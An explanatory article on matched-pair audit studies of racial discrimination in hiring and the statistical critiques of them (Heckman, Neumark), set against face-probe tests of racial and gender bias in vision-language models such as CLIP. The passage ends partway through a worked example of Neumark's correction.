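# Matched-pair audits and racial bias tests of vision-language models: what the design can and cannot separate

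## What is a matched-pair audit, and what is a face probe?

A matched-pair audit is a test for discrimination. Researchers present the same decision-maker with two applicants, matched as closely as possible on everything except a signal of race, and compare what happens to each. Social scientists have run such tests on employers, landlords and car dealers for decades. More recently, computer scientists have adapted the idea to vision-language models, AI models that take images and text together. In their version, called a face probe, they show a model faces of different races and compare its answers.

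In a matched-pair audit, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned names to fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with African-American-sounding names. In a face probe, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues took photographs of people in work settings and used image-editing software to change the apparent race and gender of the face while trying to leave everything else unchanged. They then showed a model two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed more likely to have the higher income. The model often chose versions showing white men, and it often passed over versions showing Black women regardless of the other version's race or gender.

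The two experiments look very similar, but an employer who ignores a résumé has made a decision about an applicant, while the model only guessed at a fact about a stranger. The model also had instructions to approximate how people in society might judge by appearance, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes", so a model that picked the white face may simply have been following them.

### Why a raw gap is not enough

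In 2002 the median Black worker in the United States earned $499 a week, the median Hispanic worker $424 and the median white worker $627. *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004), by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, lists these figures and explicitly draws no conclusion about discrimination from them. The groups also differ in other ways that affect pay, such as schooling. In 2000, 85 percent of white adults aged 25 and over had at least a high school degree, compared with 79 percent of Black adults and 57 percent of Hispanic adults. If schooling raises pay, some of the earnings gap would remain even if every employer ignored race.

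Schooling is a confound here, meaning a factor that goes along with the supposed cause and also affects the outcome. Confounds make it hard to work out how much of the gap is due to discrimination, but they don't show that discrimination is absent. In *Race Discrimination*, a review of the economics, Lang and Kahn-Lang Spitzer (2020) find substantial evidence that discrimination exists but say that little is known about how much it contributes to the disparities.

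The effect of discrimination on a Black worker's earnings is the difference between Y_b, what the worker earns, and Y_w, what the same worker would have earned if white. Nobody can observe both for the same worker. The National Research Council illustrates the problem with Dr. Seuss's Sneetches, creatures whose privileges depend on having a star on their bellies. The Sneetches have machines that put stars on and take them off, so an observer could see how the others treat the same Sneetch with and without a star.

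People have no such machine, so researchers compare group averages instead. This works if the groups are alike on average in everything else, and random assignment is the best way to get there. When a coin toss decides which name goes on which résumé, strong résumés end up under both kinds of name about equally often. The same goes for qualities of the résumé that nobody thought to measure. A coin toss cannot give a person a race, but it can give a sheet of paper a name, which is why audits vary the signal of race and leave race itself alone. (Image-editing software is closer to the Sneetches' machine than anything labour economists had, although it works on pictures.)

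An image confound is a visible feature other than race, such as expression or brightness, that differs between the groups of images and affects the model's answer. If younger people smile more in photographs and a model rates smiling faces as warmer, the model will appear to favour the young even when age has no effect on its ratings. This example comes from *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024), and it applies equally to race. When Hausladen and colleagues varied one feature of a face at a time, changing the smile affected the model's scores more than changing the age did.

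### Audits in person and on paper

*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* (Neumark and Rich, 2016) describes the two forms that matched-pair audits take in the job market. In an in-person audit, researchers recruit testers of different races, give them similar résumés and often train them to act, speak and dress alike. Both testers apply to the same employer, and the outcome is a job offer. In a correspondence study, the applicants exist only on paper or online, and the outcome is a callback, meaning an invitation to interview or a similar positive reply.

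The callback gap is the difference between two groups in the share of applications that get a callback. If 15 of every 100 applications under one set of names get a callback, and 10 of every 100 under another, the gap is 5 percentage points. It is also correct to say that the first group gets 50 percent more callbacks, though this makes the difference sound much larger.

Most recent research uses written applications instead of live testers. Two real people always differ in small ways, and those differences can matter a lot once researchers have matched everything else. Testers may also behave differently because they know they are part of an experiment.

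A name is the usual signal of race on a written application, but a photograph can also signal it. The National Research Council describes laboratory experiments in which psychologists attached a picture of a Black or a white person to written materials and measured whether participants responded differently. The face probe derives from these experiments as much as from the résumé studies.

### What counts as discrimination

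Economists define discrimination as different treatment of otherwise identical people from different social groups, and they usually divide it by motive. In taste-based discrimination, an employer treats members of a group worse because they don't want to deal with them, whatever they believe about the group's productivity. In statistical discrimination, an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant is relies on beliefs about the average or spread of productivity in the applicant's group. Both fit the definition because otherwise identical applicants are treated differently.

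The belief behind statistical discrimination can be false, which makes the motive harder to identify. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which participants playing employers offered wages to workers who had answered a series of questions. They offered Americans less than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. When asked what they expected, the employers wrongly thought that the Americans had done much worse, and this mistake explained most of the wage gap. Without that information, anyone who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate would have attributed the gap to dislike of Americans. A correspondence study does not measure employers' beliefs, and many different mixtures of dislike and belief would produce the same callback gap, so the gap cannot show which mixture caused it.

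Treating people differently by race, which US law calls disparate treatment, is also distinct from having unequal results by race, which it calls disparate impact. An employer who refuses to hire anyone with an arrest record applies one rule to everybody, but the rule can exclude a larger share of Black applicants. Disparate impact in employment is unlawful unless the employer has a sufficiently compelling business reason for the rule.

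The best-known case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. This disadvantaged Black employees, who were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schooling. The Supreme Court ruled against the company because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the work. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2022) use the case in *Systemic Discrimination* to distinguish direct from systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination is a response to race itself, with everything else on the application held fixed, while systemic discrimination occurs through things like diplomas that earlier discrimination has shaped.

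Audits measure only the direct part. If researchers had sent Duke Power a Black and a white applicant who both held diplomas, the written rule would have treated them the same and the audit would have found no difference. The two parts can also reinforce each other, as a field experiment in the 2025 version of the paper shows. Employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers, and workers who miss out on early jobs don't get the experience that later employers reward. A face probe has the same limit as an audit. It can show that a face changed a model's answer, but it won't detect a hiring system that ignores faces and marks applicants down for the school they went to.

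### Two kinds of vision-language model

Much of the early work on face probes tested CLIP, a model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. The name stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. CLIP does not hold conversations. It scores how well an image matches a piece of text. As *A Decade of Deep Learning* (2024) explains, it has two parts, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

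cos(i, t) = (i · t) / (‖i‖ ‖t‖)

Here i is the image's embedding and t is the text's. The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the score for images and texts that belong together and lowers it for mismatched ones. Alec Radford and colleagues trained the original model on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021).

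A face probe of CLIP tests whether some text fits the faces of one race better than those of another. Hausladen and colleagues scored faces against captions such as "a photo of a friendly person", then subtracted each face's score for a neutral caption, such as "a photo of a person". The subtraction matters because the neutral scores differed by group: Asian women scored higher than all the other groups, and Black men scored lower. Without it, a Black man's face could score as both less friendly and less unfriendly than a white man's, just because it matched every caption less well.

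The other kind, chat models, take an image along with a typed question and write a reply. Chen and colleagues tested five of them, all released in 2024 or 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Besides the choice between two pictures, they showed the models one portrait at a time and asked for a salary band, from under $20,000 to over $100,000. In a third task, the model played a hiring manager who reads a short biography, sees a portrait and recommends a salary. This task is the closest of the three to a résumé study, because the model is given qualifications and recommends how to treat someone.

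Unlike CLIP, a chat model can also refuse to answer. In the two-picture task, Chen and colleagues asked every question twice, reversing the order of the pictures, and threw out 19.2 percent of the comparisons. Most of these were refusals, and in the rest the model's choice changed with the order. Refusals were most common when the question was which person one would feel more comfortable approaching on the street. Leaving out refusals could distort a comparison if the refusal rate depended on the race of the face. The share of usable answers varied only modestly by race overall, though it varied more on the street question.

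### Two meanings of "base rate"

A population base rate is how common a trait or outcome is in a group. In 2002, for example, the median white worker earned more than the median Black worker, so a model that always picked the white face as the higher earner would get the direction of the gap right.

A response base rate is how often a model gives a certain answer regardless of which face it is shown. DeepSeek-VL2, one of the five chat models, often gave the same multiple-choice answer no matter which portrait it was shown. Its measured differences between races were therefore tiny, but this is not evidence that it treats races equally.

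An answer that follows a population base rate can count as bias under one standard but not another. Hausladen and colleagues use a neutral standard, under which CLIP shows gender bias if it ties "CEO" more closely to men than to women, even though most chief executives of large American firms are men. Someone who wanted the model to reflect actual frequencies could disagree that the same scores show bias.

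### Where the faces come from

Photographs collected from the internet and labeled by race are the easiest test faces to get, but clothing, background, lighting and expression vary along with the faces. Researchers have three better-controlled sources.

- Standardized portraits are photographs of real people taken under the same conditions, as in the Chicago Face Database. The camera and lighting stay the same, but each portrait still shows a different person.
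- Generated faces come from image-generating software and show nobody real. For the set that Hausladen and colleagues used, the software made six related faces from each of 100 random starting points, one for every combination of three races and two genders. It then varied age, smile, lighting and pose separately, which gave 18,000 images in all.
- Edited photographs start from a picture of a real person. Chen and colleagues made ten versions of each of 48 photographs, covering five races and two genders.

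Researchers can match generated or edited faces much more closely than portraits of different people. But the match then depends on the software, which may change other features of a face when it changes the race.

If a model gives different answers for Black and white faces, it may be responding to race, responding to a confound in the images, or repeating a real difference between populations that it learned in training. A strong lean towards one answer may also have hidden part of the gap. Which of these explanations does each design rule out?

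## How does holding everything but race fixed reveal discrimination?

In a correspondence study, researchers write a set of applications, give each one a signal of race at random, send them to employers, record the replies and compare the two groups. Random assignment lets them attribute a difference in replies to the signal, and much of the care in the other steps goes into protecting the randomization.

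### The five steps in practice

Bertrand and Mullainathan started from real résumés that job seekers in Boston and Chicago had posted online. They removed the names and contact details, then moved each résumé to the other city by swapping in local schools and employers, so that it no longer described a real person. They sorted the altered résumés into a better and a weaker pool, then added details such as volunteer work, computer skills or an honour to the better ones to widen the difference.

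They also needed names that employers would associate with a race. They searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names that were far more common in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they would guess. Maurice and Jerome failed this test. Both are distinctively African-American names in the birth records, but many people didn't hear them that way, so the researchers dropped them. (A name can also suggest social class, which is a separate problem.)

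For each suitable job advertisement in the Sunday *Boston Globe* or *Chicago Tribune*, they usually picked four résumés that fitted the job, two from each pool. They randomly gave African-American-sounding names to one better and one weaker résumé, and white-sounding names to the other two. They faxed most of the applications. Employers who called back reached a voicemail box, and the researchers used the messages to identify which applicant each employer wanted. They couldn't count replies by post because the addresses were fictitious, but personnel managers told them that employers hardly ever arranged interviews that way.

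In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 résumés in answer to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Résumés with white-sounding names got callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for those with African-American-sounding names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of work experience raised the chance of a callback by about 0.4 points, so a white-sounding name helped roughly as much as eight more years of experience. A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more, raising their callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent. For applicants with African-American-sounding names, the rate rose from 6.2 to 6.7 percent, an increase that could be due to chance.

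### Random assignment and matching do different jobs

This study did not quite hold everything but race fixed. The two better résumés sent to each employer had different work histories and layouts, because an employer who received the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice. Neumark and Rich describe the four applications as two matched pairs, but the researchers matched them only on general quality and fit for the job. If one employer called Emily and ignored Lakisha, the reason could have been Emily's work history rather than her name.

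Random assignment solves this problem over many advertisements, since the same résumé went out sometimes under a white-sounding name and sometimes under an African-American-sounding one. Applicants with white-sounding names averaged 7.86 years of experience and those with African-American-sounding names averaged 7.83, and 72 percent of each group had a college degree.

Neumark and Rich write the comparison as a simple regression:

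Y = α + βB + ε

In a résumé study, Y is 1 if the application gets a callback and 0 if it doesn't. B is 1 if the name sounds Black and 0 if it sounds white, and ε stands for everything else that affects the reply. The callback rate for white-sounding names is α, and β is how much a Black-sounding name changes that rate. In ordinary employment data, confounds such as schooling make B correlate with ε, which distorts the estimate of β. Randomly assigning the names removes this correlation, so the difference between the two callback rates is an unbiased estimate of β. It is right on average, though chance can make the estimate from any single study too high or too low.

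Matching reduces that chance error. Some employers call back nearly everyone and others call nobody, which makes the gap harder to see if the two groups of applications go to different employers. Sending both kinds of application to the same employer removes much of this variation from the comparison. *Audit Studies* (Gaddis, 2018), a handbook on the method, however, describes unpaired designs in which each employer receives a single application with a randomly chosen signal. The estimate is noisier, but an employer who sees only one application is less likely to discover the experiment.

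Random assignment without matching gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. The difficulty with live testers was that they were matched but not randomly assigned, so the estimate could be precise but wrong.

### Why researchers stopped sending people

The best-known audits of the American job market with live testers came from the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, which published its results for Black and white applicants in 1991. *Hiring Study Finds Strong Anti-Black Bias*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the institute borrowed the method from investigations of housing discrimination. The institute recruited ten pairs of male students, each with one Black and one white member, and sent them to apply for 476 entry-level jobs advertised in newspapers in Washington and Chicago.

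Researchers who ran such audits typically matched the testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and trained them for several days to interview alike. But researchers can't swap two testers' races halfway through a study, as they can swap the names on two résumés. If the white member of a pair was slightly more charming, he was more charming in every audit. The Institute for Research on Poverty's *Auditing for discrimination* explains that researchers need a large number of audits to separate systematic differences in treatment from random ones. More audits average out luck, such as which tester happened to meet the friendlier manager, but repeating them with the same pair only measures a lasting difference between the two testers more precisely.

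In *Detecting Discrimination*, Heckman (1998) broke the institute's results down by pair. One Chicago pair applied for 36 jobs. Only the white tester was hired in six cases, and the Black tester was never the only one hired. Another pair applied for 40 jobs, with only the Black tester hired in six cases and only the white tester in four. Some of the difference between pairs must be chance, since few audits ended with only one tester hired. But with five pairs in each city, a single badly matched pair could noticeably shift the overall result.

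The testers also knew what the study was for. Their first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination and a review of the project's design. Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that testers who expect unfair treatment may act differently in an interview, consciously or not, and that they are freer to do so because they don't need the job. Résumés avoid this problem and are cheap enough to send by the thousand.

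Jowell and Prescott-Clarke had already used paper applications in Britain by 1970 to compare immigrants with white British applicants. A limitation of paper applications is that a fictitious applicant can get no further than the callback.

### Why only some pairs reveal a gap

The following numbers are invented. Researchers send one white and one Black application to each of 1,000 employers, with these results:

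| | Black applicant called | Black applicant not called | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White applicant called** | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| **White applicant not called** | 20 | 870 | 890 |
| **Total** | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The callback rate is 11 percent for white applicants and 8 percent for Black applicants, a gap of 3 percentage points. The 60 employers who called both applicants add equally to both rates, and the 870 who called neither add nothing to either. The gap therefore comes entirely from the 70 discordant pairs, in which only one applicant got a call. That was the white applicant in 50 pairs and the Black applicant in 20, so the gap is (50 − 20) / 1,000, or 0.03.

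McNemar's test uses these 70 pairs to ask whether the gap could be luck. If the signal of race made no difference, a discordant pair would be as likely to favour one applicant as the other, and the 70 should split roughly 35 to 35. The test measures how far the actual split is from even:

χ² = (|50 − 20| − 1)² / (50 + 20) = 841 / 70 ≈ 12.0

The 1 in the numerator corrects for the fact that pairs come in whole numbers. Without it, the result is 12.9. By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and reach 12.0 about one time in 2,000.

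The other 930 pairs affect the size of the gap but not the evidence that it exists, because they don't appear in the test's formula. If another 9,000 employers had ignored both applicants, the test would still give 12.0, but the gap would shrink from 3 points to 0.3.

The benefit of pairing shows up in the standard error, which measures how much the estimated gap would typically vary if researchers repeated the study. With pairs it is

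√[(0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03²) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0083,

or 0.83 percentage points. Suppose the researchers had instead sent the same 2,000 applications to 2,000 different employers and found the same callback rates. The standard error would then be

√[(0.11 × 0.89 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 1,000] ≈ 0.0131,

or 1.31 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.4 to 4.6 points with pairs, and from about 0.4 to 5.6 without them. An unpaired study would need roughly two and a half times as many applications to be as precise.

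Pairing helps here because employers who called one applicant often called the other too. If the two replies had been unrelated, only about 9 employers would have called both, instead of 60, and pairing would not have helped. Vuolo, Uggen and Lageson (2016), in *Statistical Power in Experimental Audit Studies*, suggested a rule of thumb that a paired design needs a smaller sample when more than half of the pairs get the same reply. In a chapter of Gaddis's handbook, they later added that an unpaired design can sometimes do better even above that point. The rule can fail when callbacks are rare, because most employers then call neither applicant, which counts as the same reply. At this example's callback rates of 11 and 8 percent, about 83 percent of pairs would get the same reply even if the two replies were unrelated.

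### Reading the Urban Institute's results

Confusing the share of discordant pairs, in which only one tester succeeds, with callback or job-offer rates can make the relative gap look much larger than it is. The Los Angeles Times reported that 15 percent of the Urban Institute's white applicants and 5 percent of its Black applicants received job offers, making white applicants three times as likely to get one. These percentages match the shares of audits in which only the white tester or only the Black tester succeeded. Heckman's table covers 438 audits in the two cities. Both testers got the job in 62 of them, only the white tester in 65, only the Black tester in 23, and neither in 288. White testers succeeded in 29 percent of audits and Black testers in 19 percent. The gap is still almost 10 percentage points, but white testers were only about one and a half times as likely to get the job.

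Heckman drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same table. He noted that employers in Chicago had treated both testers alike about 86 percent of the time, and wrote that "only a zealot can see evidence in these data of pervasive discrimination". But in 147 of the 169 Chicago audits that ended in equal treatment, neither tester got the job, which gives little sign of which one the employer would prefer.

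In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, too, employers treated the two groups equally in 88 percent of advertisements, but that figure includes the 83 percent in which they called nobody. Employers treated the groups differently in most of the 220 advertisements that led to any callback. They favoured applicants with white-sounding names in 111 and those with African-American-sounding names in 46, and treated the groups equally in the other 63.

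Heckman's case is stronger for Denver, where other researchers ran an audit similar to the Urban Institute's. In 12 audits only the Black tester got the job, and in 7 only the white tester did. He also argued that qualities the researchers don't control for can produce a gap without any discrimination if they vary more in one group than in the other.

### The same design at 108 large companies

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest study of this kind so far, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They applied for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 companies, nearly all in the Fortune 500 and the rest subsidiaries of Fortune 500 companies. They aimed for 125 jobs at each company, each in a different county. They planned to send each job four pairs of applications, a day or two apart to avoid suspicion, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively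 white name in each pair. Unlike the 2004 study, this was a true pair design for names, but the rest of each application still varied at random. In total, the researchers sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 jobs.

They counted any attempt by the employer to reach the applicant by phone, email or text message within 30 days. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of applicants with white names and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. HR Brew's *Assumed white job applicants receive 9.5% more interview offers on average* (2024) puts the gap at 9.5 percent. This is a relative gap, and reading it as percentage points would overstate the difference more than fourfold.

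| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 2.0 points | Raw difference in contact rates, all 108 companies |
| 2.1 points | The same difference after adjusting for other features of the applications (2.05 before rounding) |
| 2.2 points | Difference among the 72 companies that took part in every wave of the study |
| 9 percent | The gap as a share of the contact rate for Black names |
| 12 percent | Reduction in the odds of contact for Black names |
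| 9.5 percent | Relative gap as reported by HR Brew |

The raw and adjusted figures are almost the same because random assignment had already balanced the two groups closely. Random assignment still leaves some differences by chance. Here, 47.6 percent of the white applications listed an associate degree (a two-year college qualification), compared with 48.5 percent of the Black ones. The adjustment corrects for such differences, but this one hardly mattered because listing the degree didn't affect employers' responses.

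The relative gap was 9 percent in the later study and 50 percent in the 2004 study, but in percentage points the two gaps are much closer, at 2.1 and 3.2. Employers in the later study contacted about 24 percent of all applicants, roughly three times the rate in the earlier one, so the same gap in points makes a smaller relative gap. For this reason, and because the studies sampled different employers, the two percentages don't show that discrimination fell by four fifths in twenty years. An analysis that pooled American hiring experiments from 1989 to 2015, covering 55,842 applications, found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants, according to a summary by the Russell Sage Foundation.

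### What the gap measures

A callback gap estimates the average effect of a signal of race on one stage of hiring across the employers in the sample.

An average gap can hide large differences between companies. Kline and colleagues found that companies contacted men and women at almost exactly the same rate overall, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. They found no sign that companies leaned in opposite directions on race, but the size of the gap varied widely. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap of 2.1 points is therefore larger than the gap at a typical company and much smaller than the gap at the worst ones.

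The callback is also an early stage of hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan expected that fewer interviews would lead to fewer job offers, but they could not convert their result into a gap in hiring or wages. Nor can such an audit measure discrimination in promotion, because fictitious applicants never start work. Kline and colleagues warn that an audit may also miss discrimination by employers who call both applicants but treat them differently at the interview, or who discriminate only against people with more or fewer qualifications than the fictitious applicants.

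Finally, researchers, not job seekers, choose where the fictitious applicants apply. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper advertisements, so their study left out jobs that people find through friends and relatives. Black workers may also avoid employers who they think will treat them badly. This is why Heckman objected that audits measure the average firm, while discrimination in the market depends on the marginal firm, the least welcoming one that Black workers still need to find enough jobs. If fair employers have plenty of vacancies, prejudice elsewhere may do Black workers little harm. But applicants often can't tell in advance which employers are fair. Kline and colleagues also raise the possibility that the most biased companies pay the highest wages. If so, workers who avoid them give up better-paid jobs, and discrimination adds more to the earnings gap than the callback gap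 would suggest.

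## Why can a perfectly matched study still mislead?

Heckman's other objection would hold even if researchers sampled the right employers and made the two applications identical except for the name. Punctuality, patience and getting along with colleagues affect how well someone works, but employers can't see them on a résumé and have to guess. If those guesses depend on race, callbacks can differ even though everything else on paper is the same.

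Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this argument in 1993 in a chapter of *Clear and Convincing Evidence*, the Urban Institute's book about audits. Researchers largely ignored the critique until Neumark wrote it out as a statistical model and proposed a correction in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

### When employers expect different averages

Neumark's model splits a worker's productivity P into two parts:

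P = βXᴵ + Xᴵᴵ

Xᴵ stands for the qualifications on the application, such as years of experience, and β for how much each unit of them is worth to the employer. Xᴵᴵ is everything relevant that the application leaves out. (In the regression in the previous section, β was the effect of race. Here it is the value of a qualification, and race gets its own symbol, γ. Neumark also includes a term for the firm, which is the same for both applicants and cancels out.)

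It is easiest to start with an employer who offers a wage, T, equal to the worker's productivity plus an adjustment for race:

T = P + γR

R is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one. A negative γ is taste-based discrimination, because it means an employer pays Black workers less than white workers whom the employer considers equally productive.

Researchers can give both applicants the same Xᴵ. They can't do this for Xᴵᴵ, so the employer falls back on the average they expect in each group, E_B(Xᴵᴵ) for Black applicants and E_W(Xᴵᴵ) for white ones. The matched qualifications cancel, and the difference between the two offers is

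T_B − T_W = γ + [E_B(Xᴵᴵ) − E_W(Xᴵᴵ)]

The part in brackets is statistical discrimination. The study measures only the sum of the two parts, not the split between them.

The law may not require separating the two kinds of discrimination. Neumark points out that American employers are not allowed to fill gaps in an application with assumptions based on race, so American law treats the combined effect as discrimination. European Union law is less explicit, but Neumark and Rich conclude that it also appears to prohibit both kinds.

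Economists distinguish the two motives because they call for different remedies. An employer who relies on group averages because better information is missing should rely on them less when applications contain more of it, but more information would not reduce distaste. Some researchers have used this difference to tell the motives apart. Philip Oreopoulos sent out résumés in Canada with Chinese, Indian, Pakistani and other names, and varied details that bore on how well the applicant spoke English. Employers in the study said in a survey that they took a foreign name or foreign schooling as a sign of possible language problems. But Neumark and Rich report that in many cases the gaps did not match what that explanation would predict. Michael Ewens, Bryan Tomlin and Liang Choon Wang got a different result when they wrote to American landlords under Black and white names. The gaps they found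 could shrink when the message included more information, which they took as evidence of statistical discrimination.

### How closer matching can magnify a small difference

With live testers, the employer does see some of Xᴵᴵ, such as whether one tester is more charming than the other. Heckman and Siegelman argued that matching can make the resulting bias worse, because the testers then differ only on the traits that researchers failed to match.

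In a made-up example, an employer meets two testers and hires whichever seems better. The white tester is slightly more charming, which is worth 0.1 units to the employer. The testers also differ in other ways that vary from visit to visit and favour neither of them on average. These other differences have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 unit, so the white tester gets the job 54 percent of the time. If the researchers match the pair much more carefully and cut that standard deviation to 0.1, the white tester gets the job 84 percent of the time. The charm is still worth 0.1 units, but the gap between their hiring rates has grown from 8 percentage points to 68.

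Matching can also remove a difference that was offsetting another one. If the white tester is more charming and the Black tester is more experienced, the two differences might cancel out. Matching the testers on experience would then leave nothing to offset the white tester's charm.

In a reply reported by the National Research Council, the statistician Susan Murphy showed that an audit's average result is unbiased as long as researchers match the testers on every qualification whose distribution differs by race. But researchers can't tell whether they have done so, particularly in hiring, where nobody knows exactly what employers look for. Rental audits are simpler because landlords have fewer legitimate concerns. In a national housing audit in 2000, researchers also recorded the testers' real incomes, education and experience of testing to see whether these affected the results.

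Written applications largely avoid this problem, but not the next one.

### A gap without distaste or pessimism

If employers had no distaste for either group and expected the same average Xᴵᴵ in both, the difference in wage offers would be zero. But Heckman and Siegelman showed that callback rates can still differ, because a callback is a yes-or-no decision.

In the model, an employer calls an applicant whose perceived productivity exceeds a threshold, c:

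βXᴵ + Xᴵᴵ + γR > c

Assume that Xᴵᴵ follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on zero in both groups. Its standard deviation is σ_W for white applicants and σ_B for Black applicants. A white applicant gets a callback if Xᴵᴵ is greater than c − βXᴵ. Dividing by σ_W turns this into a question about a standard bell curve, and because the curve is symmetrical, the probability of a callback is

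Pr(white) = Φ[(βXᴵ − c) / σ_W]

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve that lies below z. The same steps for Black applicants give

Pr(Black) = Φ[(βXᴵ + γ − c) / σ_B]

If γ is zero, the only difference between the two formulas is the standard deviation. Let it be 1 for white applicants and 0.8 for Black applicants. When the résumés are one unit below the threshold, the callback rates are Φ(−1) = 15.9 percent and Φ(−1/0.8) = Φ(−1.25) = 10.6 percent. The rates for other résumés follow in the same way:

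| Résumé relative to threshold | White callbacks | Black callbacks | White minus Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units below | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.7 points |
| 1 unit below | 15.9% | 10.6% | 5.3 points |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 1 unit above | 84.1% | 89.4% | −5.3 points |
| 2 units above | 97.7% | 99.4% | −1.7 points |

With résumés one unit below the threshold, white applicants get 50 percent more callbacks, the same relative gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found between white-sounding and Black-sounding names. In this example, the gap comes entirely from the difference in spread.

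An applicant with a weak résumé is worth calling only if their unseen qualities are unusually good, and a group in which those qualities vary more contains more such people. An applicant with a strong résumé is worth calling unless their unseen qualities are unusually bad, and the more varied group also contains more people like that. The same employers can therefore appear to discriminate against Black applicants in one study and in their favour in another, depending on how strong the researchers made the résumés.

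A difference in spread can also hide real discrimination. Suppose employers mark every Black applicant down by 0.2 units (γ = −0.2). With résumés one unit above the threshold, the Black callback rate becomes Φ[(1 − 0.2)/0.8] = Φ(1), or 84.1 percent. This equals the white rate, so the study would find no discrimination. Heckman therefore warned that audits can hide real discrimination as well as find discrimination where there is none.

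Neumark checked the argument on simulated datasets, each with 2,000 Black and 2,000 white applicants and a standard deviation 1.5 times as large for the white applicants. The simulation included no discrimination, but the estimated effect of being Black ranged from about −10 points with weak résumés to +10 points with strong ones.

The model doesn't explain why callback rates in correspondence studies fall between 0 and 100 percent. Employers in these studies never see Xᴵᴵ, so all those who read the same résumé under the same name should make the same decision. Neumark suggests two possible explanations. The same unseen trait may be worth more at some firms than at others, or each employer may guess the applicant's level of the trait, with the guesses varying as widely as the trait does in the applicant's group.

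### Which way does the bias run?

The direction of the bias depends on which group has the wider spread and on whether the résumés fall above or below the threshold.

Economists disagree about whether unseen traits vary more among Black or white workers. Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain, whose 1977 paper was an early model of statistical discrimination, thought it plausible that they vary more among Black workers. Heckman suggested that a wider spread among white workers, combined with weak résumés, could account for the audit results. In 1999, Neumark found no evidence that employers are better informed about white workers, and his imprecise estimates pointed in the opposite direction. Theory gives a clearer reason to expect a difference by age. In *Experimental Age Discrimination Evidence and the Heckman Critique*, Neumark, Burn and Button (2016) note that people invest in their skills to different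 degrees over a career, so older applicants may vary more than younger ones in ways a résumé doesn't show.

Researchers also have reasons to avoid both weak and very strong résumés. Weak résumés get few callbacks, which makes a gap between groups harder to detect. Employers may pass over very strong ones because they expect the applicant to get a better offer elsewhere. Neumark says it may be impossible to establish how fictitious résumés compare with the real ones employers receive.

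Within the model, though, if employers call fewer than half of the white applicants, the résumés must be below the threshold, because Φ(z) is less than one half only when z is negative. Bertrand and Mullainathan's callback rate was about 8 percent. If the model is right, their résumés were well below the threshold, and any difference in spread favoured the group that varied more.

### Is a difference in spread discrimination?

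An employer may call Emily but ignore Lakisha's identical application, believing that people named Lakisha vary less. This still treats identical applications differently by race, so it fits economists' definition of discrimination. Neumark calls it "second-moment" statistical discrimination because it depends on the variance (the second moment) rather than the average.

He gives two reasons for separating it from γ. As far as he knows, legal writers have not treated assumptions about variance as discriminatory. He also thinks the effect arises largely because the research sets all the résumés at about the same level, whereas real applicants cover a wider range. In the example above, the two gaps of 5.3 points would cancel if half the résumés were one unit below the threshold and half were one unit above.

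The cancellation works only because those résumés fall evenly on both sides of the threshold. If most real applicants fall short of it, as they would for any job with many more applicants than interviews, the group with the wider spread would get more callbacks in real life too. This effect would then be part of what Black applicants face, and γ alone would leave it out.

### Neumark's correction

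A single pair of callback rates cannot separate γ from the difference in spread. Neumark's solution is to send résumés of different quality and compare how much a better résumé helps each group.

In the model, each callback rate corresponds to a z-score, the value at which Φ equals that rate. Each unit of résumé quality raises the z-score by β/σ_W for white applicants and by β/σ_B for Black applicants. The more a group's unseen traits vary, the less a given improvement raises its z-score, because those traits matter more by comparison. If β is the same in both groups, dividing the white increase by the Black one gives σ_B/σ_W, the ratio of the spreads.

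In the running example, researchers send some résumés that are one unit below the threshold and others that are one unit above. They don't know the spreads or γ, but they observe the callback rates and can work out the z-scores:

| | Weaker résumé | Better résumé | Increase in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 15.9% (z = −1.00) | 84.1% (z = 1.00) | 2.00 |
| Black, no discrimination | 10.6% (z = −1.25) | 89.4% (z = 1.25) | 2.50 |
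| Black, marked down by 0.2 | 6.7% (z = −1.50) | 84.1% (z = 1.00) | 2.50 |

In both Black rows, the ratio of spreads is 2.00/2.50 = 0.8, which is correct. Multiplying a Black z-score by this ratio puts it on the same scale as the white one, and any difference that remains is γ:

No discrimination: γ = 0.8 × (−1.25) − (−1.00) = 0

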